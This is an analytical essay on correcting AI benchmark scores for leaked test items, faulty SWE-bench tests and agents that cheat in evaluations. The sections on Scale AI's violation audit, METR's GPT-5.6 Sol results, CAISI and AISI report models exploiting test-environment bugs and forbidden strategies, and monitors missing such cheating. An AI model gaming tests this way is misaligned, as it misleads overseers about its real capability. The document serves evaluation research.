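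The approximation should be better for 400 items. In another experiment, the formula gave between 208 and 371 items. The researchers repeatedly doubled the number of items, and the audits reached 80% power by 256 or 512. I would still treat the 25% in the example as optimistic.

The control groups can cause larger errors than the formula. In six set-ups, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly without using the model. A detector might then flag the difference in subject matter as memorization, which is how Zarzecki and colleagues got false alarms.

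The seen controls also have to resemble the real leaks. Shihab and colleagues leaked reading questions into a small model's training data in different ways, with four copies of each. Exact copies raised the detector score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. Leaking only the answers had no measurable effect. If auditors use exact copies as controls but the real leaks are paraphrases, they will underestimate c by about 30%. If only an answer key leaked, they will probably find nothing, and their upper limit will be wrong however many items they test.

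Outside auditors of a closed model usually can't get suitable control groups, because they don't know what data the model was trained on, but the developer can create them.

### Planting test items

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items into the training data a known number of times and hold others back. Because the developer chooses the items at random, the two groups are alike in subject and difficulty. They can serve as seen and unseen controls for a detector, and comparing them shows how much a leak raises the pass rate.

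To test whether this can correct an inflated score, they used a pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters each. One model never saw the inserted items, so its score was taken as the true score the other would have had without the leak. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 tests of 500 items each, with 150 items (30%) leaked per test, and compared four estimators of the true score.

The naive estimator uses the observed score without correction. The other three use one or both of two predictions for each item: ℓ, the probability that the item leaked, and q, the probability that the model could have solved it unaided. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

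- Dropping gives each item a weight of 1 − ℓ, so items that probably leaked count for little.
- Imputing ignores the marks and averages q over all items.
- The combined estimator averages ℓ·q + (1 − ℓ)·y. It uses the real mark for items that look clean and the prediction for items that look leaked.

For ℓ, they used the planted items to fit a two-parameter curve that converts a detector score into a probability. For q, they used the confidence of another model, Qwen3 8B, in the correct answer. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors on MMLU, in percentage points. In the last three columns, the leaked items had 64 or 256 copies each and were all easy, all medium or all hard for the model.

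| Estimator | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Dropping | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputing | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

When leaks are random and heavy, dropping alone halves the 13.1-point error, and the combined estimator reduces it to 1.8 points. With a single copy per item, the score is not very inflated, and correction makes little difference.

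The error in the observed score depended heavily on whether the leaked items were easy or hard. In both cases, 30% of the test leaked and copying was equally heavy. The score was almost right when the leaked items were easy and 29.2 points off when they were hard, close to the 30-point maximum that 150 items can add.

### Why dropping suspected items fails

Suppose the 150 leaked items are the hardest in the test and the model can solve none of them unaided. It passes all 150 because of the leak, along with 210 of the 350 clean items, so it scores 360 out of 500, or 72%. Its true score is 210/500, or 42%. An auditor who finds and drops every leaked item gets 210/350, or 60%. This is still 18 points too high, because the remaining items are easier than the test as a whole.

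A better detector can't fix this, because the auditor has to estimate how many of the 150 items the model could have solved without the leak, which is the purpose of imputing. On MMLU, imputing reduced the error for hard leaks only to 10.5 points, because Qwen3 8B's predictions for hard items were off by about 15 points on average. Its predictions for easy items were about as far off, and there imputing increased the error from 0.5 to 15.5 points.

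No estimator did well in both cases, so auditors need to know something about which items leaked before choosing one. They may be able to find this out when leaks are heavy, because the detector recognised MMLU items with 64 or more copies almost perfectly. Auditors could then check whether the flagged items are ones that other models find hard. With a single copy per item, however, the detector was barely better than chance.

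The other benchmarks mostly showed the same pattern. For hard leaks, imputing with Qwen3 8B beat dropping on HellaSwag, the physical-reasoning test PIQA, the trivia test PopQA and the fill-in version of WinoGrande. The exception was multiple-choice WinoGrande, where imputing raised the error from 1.7 points for the uncorrected score to 11.0.

Singh and colleagues proposed another way to drop items, which needs no planted examples. It sets the cut-off for "leaked" where the score on the full test exceeds the score on the unflagged items by the most standard errors. In most of the simulated settings, this rule flagged about 60% of the items, twice as many as had leaked. The share of items it flags is therefore not a safe estimate of c.

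### What ten planted examples can do

Wei and colleagues also report that ten planted examples are enough to calibrate the detector for dropping. This is plausible because the curve has only two parameters, the examples are spread evenly across different numbers of copies, and heavy leaks are easy to recognise. Planting therefore appears to take very little effort.

The main result applies only to random leaks with 64 or 256 exact copies per item, not to paraphrases. It does not show that ten examples are enough to recognise single copies, and dropping still fails when the leaks are concentrated on hard items. Imputing needed several hundred examples to match dropping.

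Ten examples do not give a range for c either, because the average predicted leak probability depends partly on the mix of seen and unseen items the developer chose for calibration. That mix may not resemble the benchmark's.

Calibrating on other text has similar limits. When the researchers planted Wikipedia passages instead of test items and used a simpler detector, dropping items reduced the error for heavy random leaks on MMLU from 13.1 to 5.5 points, but raised the error for single copies on HellaSwag from 0.9 to 5.7 points.

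Developers who can keep test items out of the training data can simply test the model on those items, which Wei and colleagues include as a baseline. Even with about 4,000 calibration items, dropping had an error of 6.4 points on MMLU with heavy random leaks. By my calculation, about 70 fresh questions of the same kind would do as well, and they would also work if the original leaks were concentrated on hard items. The combined estimator is a better argument for planting, but only when leaks are random and the developer has enough examples to predict which items the model could have solved. Its error of 1.8 points is then smaller than a few hundred fresh questions could achieve.

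## SWE-bench: passes that were not earned and correct fixes that were rejected

Leaks are only one source of error in a coding benchmark score. The tests that grade each fix can also accept wrong code or reject correct code, so the true score can be higher or lower than the observed one. Several groups have audited SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, for both kinds of error.

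### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or change request, that the developers of a Python project have already resolved. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second set passes both before and after the developers' fix, and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The model cannot see the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

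The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not to separate every correct fix from every wrong one. At first the main worry was that the tests were too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned in 2024 that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve, so the benchmark systematically underestimated models. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version.

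### Wrong patches that pass

The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on the passing patches of three coding tools. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the developers' own patch passed, ignoring unstable tests and tests of coding style.

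| Tool | Observed score | Passing patches that failed the full tests | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 26 of 311 (8.4%) | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 23 of 301 (7.6%) | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 19 of 265 (7.2%) | 49.2% |

The scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points. But a patch can pass every existing test and still be wrong, so for each passing patch, Wang and colleagues also had a language model write new tests that would pass on either that patch or the developers' patch and fail on the other. On these tests, 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patch.

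Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. They could not judge the other 51 because their issues did not specify the behaviour in enough detail. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by 6.4 points on average.

That estimate treats all 51 uncertain patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the unearned share, r, would be about 31%, and the average score of 58.5% would fall to 40.5% instead of 52%. So r is only partially identified, between 11% and 31%, because inspecting more patches would not reveal what the vague issues were meant to require.

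The measured share also depends on how thorough the new tests are. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add tests and found original tests that were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had language models write plausible but wrong patches, then write tests to catch them. It also ran both sets of tests on the same 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The UTBoost tests rejected 105 patches (1.0%) and the SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%).

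Stronger tests can also reject correct code. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new SWE-ABS tests at first required behaviour specific to the developers' patch. The researchers corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. When they excluded the 53 tasks instead, the tests rejected 15.2%.

### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether model limitations explained the remaining failures. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

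In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix need not have. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One such description covers a single issue, while the tests come from a change that resolved three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

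The 82 flawed tasks (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of the 500. If a model fails all 82 but could fix them as described, its true score is 16.4 points higher than its observed score. The sensitivity band therefore extends above the observed score as well as below it.

The real correction is probably smaller for most models, because they may be unable to fix some of the 82 tasks and may pass others despite the flaws. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. If all 31 are among the 82, at most 51 correct fixes could have failed, which would add 10.2 points to its score.

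The 16.4-point limit assumes that the audit found every task whose tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept at least one kind of fix, but might reject others.

Passes like GPT-5.2's are also awkward to correct for. If the model could have fixed the bug as described and used its memory only to satisfy a hidden requirement, the pass came from a leak but the task still belongs in θ.

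OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced some of the developers' fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. OpenAI gives examples rather than a rate, so the experiment shows that c is above zero but sets no upper limit on it.

In the SWE-ABS study, the agent that led the leaderboard passed 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%), but only 311 (62.2%) with the stronger tests. If those tests caught every wrong patch and rejected no correct one, 62.2% is the lower end of the band for its true score. If all 394 passes were earned and the agent could also fix the 82 flawed tasks, its true score is 476 out of 500, or 95.2%. Allowing for both kinds of error gives a band 33 points wide, compared with about 7 points for the sampling interval.

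OpenAI could narrow the band by publishing which tasks are flawed. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that it did not release these labels, which would let anyone calculate a score on the 418 remaining tasks. Without them, the leader's pass rate on those tasks could be anywhere from 74.6% to 94.3%, depending on how many of its 394 passes were on flawed tasks.

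### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 1,865 problems from 41 projects. Scale Labs says these problems may take a professional engineer hours or days. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Five months later OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

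Among these flaws, strict tests, incomplete instructions and misleading prompts make correct work fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete fixes pass. The agents flagged low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and it was the issue the engineers named most often in 9.4%. About 30 to 69 tasks could therefore inflate a score, and about 170 to 180 could lower it.

Adding all of those 170 to 180 tasks to a model's score would be a mistake, because models can pass some broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the reviewing agents called broken. It may have done so by guessing the hidden requirement or getting it from a leak. Still, all 144 failures could be on broken tasks, so the audit cannot rule out even a true score of 100%.

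A benchmark with low scores can also have weak tests. The best agent in the SWE-ABS data had scored only 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, but when SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-ABS chose the 150 from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop on the full benchmark would probably be smaller.

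### Scale AI's audit of passing runs

Even a correct patch does not show ability if the agent did not work it out. Detecting this requires a record of the whole run. In the Scale AI study, Luo and colleagues sorted 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks into three categories.

- A legitimate pass reflects the ability that the task is meant to test. This is the default unless a judge finds evidence against it.
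- An unearned pass does not reflect that ability, but there is too little evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the test.
- A violation is an unearned pass with direct evidence of how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

A program first searched each run for warning signs. A language model then assigned the run a category, and a second model challenged that choice. If the two disagreed, a third model decided. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

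Luo and colleagues compared models from one developer on matched tasks, which all the compared models had passed. The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, where the newest models had fewer passes to match.

| Model | Matched tasks with a confirmed violation | Share | 95% Wilson interval | Other tasks with unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24.5% | 14.6% to 38.1% | 0 |
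| Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73.5% | 59.7% to 83.8% | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11.1% | 4.4% to 25.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 | 1.9% | 0.5% to 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68.3% | 58.8% to 76.4% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% | 0% to 3.9% | 4 |

The last column also matters for correcting a score. GPT-5.1 Codex has a violation rate of only 1.9%, but 31 of its 104 passed tasks (29.8%) had an unearned pass of one kind or the other.

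Some of the fall in the violation rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is a selection effect. If a model stops exploiting a task that it cannot solve honestly, it fails the task, which then drops out of the denominator because the rate covers only passed tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 66.7%, compared with 73.5% on all the matched tasks it passed. Selection therefore explains only about 7 points of the 62-point fall. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the rest to better alignment, because the test environments may also have changed.

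The intervals in the table allow for the limited number of tasks but not for mistakes by the judges. In the human check, the two authors agreed on 34 of 39 runs (87%), but they would have agreed on about 83% by chance because most runs got the same label. Counting all three categories separately, they agreed on 31 runs, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all of them. Finding no errors in 31 runs is still consistent with an error rate of up to 11%. The judges are probably least reliable on the other 8 runs, where the two authors disagreed.

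### Why these shares do not apply to a full score

Fable 5 had no violations on 26.5% of its matched tasks. Multiplying a score of 0.80 by that share would give 0.21, which would be a poor estimate of θ.

First, the audited tasks do not represent the whole benchmark. The Anthropic models attempted a sample of 70 public tasks, and the table covers only those that all the compared models passed. The OpenAI models attempted a different set of 104 tasks, and both GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol passed every one. This pass rate is far above any score OpenAI reported for the full public set, so these 104 tasks were probably easier to solve or to exploit than the rest.

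Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while the other models had one. A task counts if any attempt contains a violation, so the rate for Opus 4.7 looks higher than it would with a single attempt.

Violation rates also vary greatly between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 68.3% of its matched tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 12.8% in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 4.2% in a benchmark of writing software tests. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to outside information, so two models' rates on the same benchmark may differ because one had more opportunity to commit violations.

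Subtracting all the violations gives only a lower bound for θ on the audited tasks, as with the Anti-Hack score, because the model might have solved some of the affected tasks unaided. The bound is guaranteed only if the judges found every violation.

### When two models share the same false-positive rate

Many readers only want to know which of two models is better, and this can be easier to establish than either true score. Suppose models A and B have the same false-positive rate, f. Then

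pA = θA + f·(1 − θA) and pB = θB + f·(1 − θB)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives pA − pB = (1 − f)(θA − θB), so

θA − θB = (pA − pB)/(1 − f)

The true gap has the same sign as the observed gap and is larger. For example, if A scores 0.80, B scores 0.70 and f is 0.20, the true scores are 0.75 and 0.625, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12.5. B gains more from spurious passes because it leaves more tasks unsolved. If the grader also rejects the same share of both models' correct fixes, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the gap by Se − f instead of 1 − f, and the order stays the same as long as Se is larger than f.

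Two models' bands can therefore overlap even when one model is ahead. If f is between 0 and 0.20, a model that scored 0.72 has a band from 0.65 to 0.72, and one that scored 0.70 has a band from 0.625 to 0.70. These bands overlap, but if f is the same for both models, the first is ahead by 2 to 2.5 points (before sampling error).

### How different the rates must be

The order can change only if the errors affect the models differently. If the grader rejects no correct fixes, a model with score p and unearned share r has a corrected score of θ = p(1 − r). Suppose A scores 0.80, B scores 0.70, and all of B's passes are earned. A falls behind when 0.80 × (1 − rA) is less than 0.70, so rA must exceed 1 − 0.70/0.80, or 12.5%. This is the breakdown point of the conclusion that A is better.

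On a test of 500 tasks, A passes 400 and B passes 350. At the breakdown point, 50 of A's passes are spurious. That is an eighth of its passes but a third of the 150 tasks it cannot solve, so the breakdown point is f = 33%.

A smaller lead takes far fewer unearned passes to reverse. The top two agents in the SWE-ABS study scored 78.8% and 77.4%, a difference of 7 tasks. If only the leader has unearned passes, the order reverses once they make up more than 1.8% of its passes.

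### The breakdown frontier

In practice B's passes may be unearned too. Masten and Poirier (2019), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, extend the breakdown point to two doubtful assumptions at once. They start from a conclusion and find all the combinations of assumptions under which it follows. They call this set the robust region and its boundary the breakdown frontier. They developed the method for studies of treatments and used it to test claims about how being a child soldier affects later wages.

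For models A and B, the frontier is where the two true scores are equal:

0.80 × (1 − rA) = 0.70 × (1 − rB)

which gives

rA = 0.125 + 0.875·rB

The table shows A's true lead over B in points. The frontier separates the positive numbers from the negative ones, and A is better everywhere above it.

| | rB = 0% | rB = 10% | rB = 20% | rB = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rA = 0% | 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
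| rA = 10% | 2 | 9 | 16 | 23 |
| rA = 20% | −6 | 1 | 8 | 15 |
| rA = 30% | −14 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| rA = 40% | −22 | −15 | −8 | −1 |
| **Frontier (rA)** | **12.5%** | **21.3%** | **30.0%** | **38.8%** |

If the rates are known only as ranges, the tester should use the highest possible rate for A and the lowest for B. A range of 0 to 30% for B does not make A's lead more secure, because B's rate might be zero, which would leave the frontier at 12.5%. Auditors can raise the frontier only by showing that B has some unearned passes.

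In the SWE-ABS study, stronger tests rejected 21.1% of the leader's passing patches and 15.5% of the runner-up's. Given the runner-up's rate, the leader's breakdown point, above which it falls behind the runner-up, is 17.0%. The order therefore reversed, with the leader at 62.2% and the runner-up at 65.4%. The leader dropped to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. However, the new gap of 3.2 points could be due to chance if the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger pool.

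The frontier also has sampling error because it depends on the observed scores. Masten and Poirier recommend a lower confidence limit, since the aim is to find assumptions under which the conclusion is safe. If two models score 0.80 and 0.70 on 500 tasks each and their results are treated as independent, the 95% lower limit for the first breakdown point is about 7%, compared with a point estimate of 12.5%. The limit would be higher if the models took the same tasks and tended to pass the same ones.

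Rejected correct fixes can also reverse the order. A leads by 50 tasks, and each spurious pass by A or correct fix by B that the tests reject reduces that lead by one. If a tenth of B's 150 failures were really correct, the lead would shrink by 15 tasks and A's breakdown point would fall from 12.5% to 8.75%. If a third were correct, the breakdown point would be zero. The 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified are enough to erase the lead, but only if they affect the models unequally. When the same tests reject correct fixes by both models, both true scores are higher than the measured ones by the same amount, and the lead stays the same.

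Luo and colleagues' data contain a larger possible reversal. On the 70 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with one attempt each, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed 36. Fable 5 had violations on 39 tasks and Fable 5.1 on 4. If those tasks are not counted as passes, Fable 5.1 leads by 32 to 13. But Fable 5 might have solved some of its 39 without a violation. If it could have solved at least 24, it is still the better model on this sample, and if it could have solved fewer than 20, it is not. From 20 to 23, the ranking depends on how many of its own 4 tasks Fable 5.1 could have solved without a violation. Testers could find out more by rerunning both models on those tasks after closing the routes that made the violations possible.

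## Agent evaluations with cheating: GPT-5.6 Sol and two government institutes

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating when the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

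The results are 50% time horizons. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to complete it. It runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

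| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | beyond 270 hours | – |

At 167 working hours a month, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work, while 13 hours is less than two working days.

### The three scorings as pass rates

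The three methods are easier to compare on a plain pass rate. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 50 are honest passes, 12 are passes by cheating and 38 are failures. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 0.50. If it counts as success, the score is 0.62. If the tester discards the 12 cheating runs, the score is 50/88, or 0.57.

If the model would have solved x of the 12 tasks without cheating, its true score is (50 + x)/100, but nobody knows x. Counting cheating as failure sets x to 0 and counting it as success sets x to 12, so the two resulting scores are the ends of a sensitivity band.

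Discarding gives a single figure inside the band, which is right only if x is 6.8. The model would then have solved 57% of the tasks it cheated on, the same share as in the other 88 runs. So discarding, like dropping leaked items from a test, assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model can solve the task. This is doubtful, because a model that can solve a task has less need of a shortcut. If the model could have solved only 2 of the 12, the true score is 0.52 and discarding overstates it by almost 5 points.

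*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models on text games, reports a score of this kind. Its "hack-free win rate" is the chance that a model wins a game, given that it did not hack that game. This describes performance on the unhacked games fairly, but it measures ability over all the games only if the hacked ones were equally hard.

Failed cheating attempts can also push the discard score outside the range between the other two scores. Suppose 8 of the 38 failures were cheating attempts. Discarding all 20 cheating runs then gives 50/80, or 0.625, which is higher than the score with cheating counted as success. These 8 failures also widen the band, because the model might have succeeded in those runs if it had worked on the task instead of trying to cheat. The true score could therefore be as high as 0.70.

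### Why the time horizon varies so much more

A gap of 12 points in the pass rate is large but manageable. METR's horizons differ by a factor of more than 20 because of the step from pass rates to task lengths. METR's curve has the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·ln(h/t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The odds of success are p/(1 − p). At t = h the odds are 1, so the chance of success is 50%.

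A simplified suite has only 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, in equal numbers. The model passes 80% of the 1-hour tasks, all honestly. On the 16-hour tasks, it passes 45% of its runs honestly and another 22% by cheating. These rates are invented to give horizons similar to METR's. With only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both pass rates.

| Cheating runs | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | β | 50% time horizon |
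|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | 45% | 0.57 | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 58% | 0.39 | 36 hours |
| As successes | 67% | 0.24 | 290 hours |

Counting cheating as success raises the pass rate over the whole suite by just 11 points, from 62.5% to 73.5%, but makes the horizon 26 times longer.

This follows from the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 on the 1-hour tasks. If cheating counts as failure, the odds fall below 1 to 1 by 16 hours, so the curve crosses 50% before that. If cheating counts as success, they are still about 2 to 1 at 16 hours. The 16-fold increase in task length has roughly halved the odds, so halving them again to reach 1 to 1 takes roughly another 16-fold increase, to 16 × 16 = 256 hours (290 by the exact formula). If the pass rate on the 16-hour tasks were 75%, the horizon would be about 630,000 hours, and at 80% the curve would be flat and never cross 50%.

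Passes obtained by cheating on long tasks thus raise the curve and flatten it. On a flat curve, small differences in pass rate correspond to large differences in task length. Near the 50% point, one percentage point of pass rate changes the horizon by about 7% when β is 0.57 and by 16% when β is 0.24.

METR's suite makes this worse because it has few long tasks. According to METR, only 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the data. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

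The curve can also be flat in the middle of the data. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A few disputed passes could move a weak model's horizon a long way between 2 and 30 minutes.

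### Counting cheating as failure may not give the lowest horizon

Scoring the cheating passes as failures always gives the lower end of the band for a pass rate, but not necessarily for a fitted horizon. In an experiment described in its research note on modelling assumptions, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With fewer failures on short tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

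The reverse can happen when a tester marks cheating on short tasks as failure. In the two-length suite, suppose the pass rate on 16-hour tasks is 57%, which puts the horizon at 32 hours. If the tester finds that an eighth of the passes on 1-hour tasks came from cheating and counts those runs as failures, the pass rate on 1-hour tasks drops from 80% to 70%. This flattens the curve and raises the horizon to 64 hours, so the model looks twice as capable.

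To get a valid band for the horizon, testers would have to refit the curve for many combinations, such as counting cheating as failure on short tasks and as success on long ones. Publishing a band for the pass rate within each bracket of task length is simpler. Those bands stay modest and show which brackets have no data from runs without cheating.

### What METR concluded

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. The published intervals do not cover the disagreement between the scoring methods, because each interval is calculated as if one method were correct and includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Without a way to choose between the methods, the range starts at about 5 hours and has no useful upper limit.

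How the model compares with others also depends on the scoring method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos if cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, its horizon is more than 20 times that of Opus 4.6.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. A safety conclusion like this depends on an upper bound on the model's capability, which the time horizon could not provide. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. Undetected cheating in those scores would matter less for this conclusion, since it would make the model look more capable than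 it is.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. These add data at the long-task end of the curve, so testers have to extrapolate less, but testers still have to decide how to score a cheating run.

### When a monitor gives only a lower limit

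Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having found all the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. A run that passes by cheating still counts as a success if METR doesn't flag it.

The figures from the US centre CAISI show what can be done with a count of this kind. Hamin and Edelman report the share of all runs that models passed by cheating:

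- at least 0.3% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges
- at least 0.1% and 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified, for two kinds of cheating
- at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities

These are averages over several models, so they are a poor guide to any single one. In CAISI's detailed counts, all five runs behind the 0.2% came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, so the rate was 1.0% for o4-mini and zero for the other four. Both runs behind the 0.1% came from o3, and three of the four on Cybench came from GPT-5.

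A lower limit on cheating lowers only the upper end of the band for the true score. Suppose a model scores 50% on CVE-Bench and 4.8% of its runs are confirmed cheating passes. If cheating passes count as failures, the true score θ is p − q, where q is again the share of all runs with a spurious pass. Since q is at least 4.8%, θ is at most 45.2%. The lower end stays at zero because all the other passes could be spurious too.

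But if θ is meant to include tasks that the model cheated on but could have solved honestly, the upper end remains 50%, because those 4.8% of runs might all have been on such tasks.

### Correcting for what the monitor missed

To raise the lower end above zero, the tester needs a limit on how much the monitor misses. If it catches at least a share v of the spurious passes and detects them in a share d of runs, then

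q ≤ d/v

With d = 4.8% and at most half of the cheating missed, v is at least 0.5 and q is at most 9.6%, so the true score is between 40.4% and 45.2%. The lower end depends heavily on the share of cheating assumed to be missed.

| Largest share missed | Highest possible q | Lowest true score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 45.2% |
| A quarter | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Half | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| Three quarters | 19.2% | 30.8% |
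| Nine tenths | 48.0% | 2.0% |

One way to estimate v is to run the monitor on transcripts already known to contain cheating. If it catches 18 of 20, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit for v is 72%, so q is at most 6.7% (ignoring the sampling error in d). This assumes that the known cases are as hard to detect as the rest, but they may well be easier because they have already been detected.

Reviewing unflagged passes, which make up 45.2% of all runs in the example, avoids that assumption. Suppose people read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find no cheating. The one-sided 95% upper limit on undetected cheating is then 3.0% of the unflagged passes, or 1.3% of all runs. Adding the detected 4.8% gives a q of at most 6.1%, so the true score is at least 43.9%. This bound still depends on the reviewers recognising cheating when they read it.

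Accounting for false alarms lowers the estimate of q to d·u/v, where u is the share of detections that are real. CAISI could set u close to 1 because people validated every successful case it reported.

However, CAISI's choice of cut-off affects v. In its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models each read a transcript and rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence that it contained cheating. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. A lower cut-off would have sent more false alarms to the human reviewers, but it could have caught some of the missed cases, which matter more for the lower end of the band.

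### Attempts at AISI

In July 2026, the UK institute AISI counted attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, including failed attempts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
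| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

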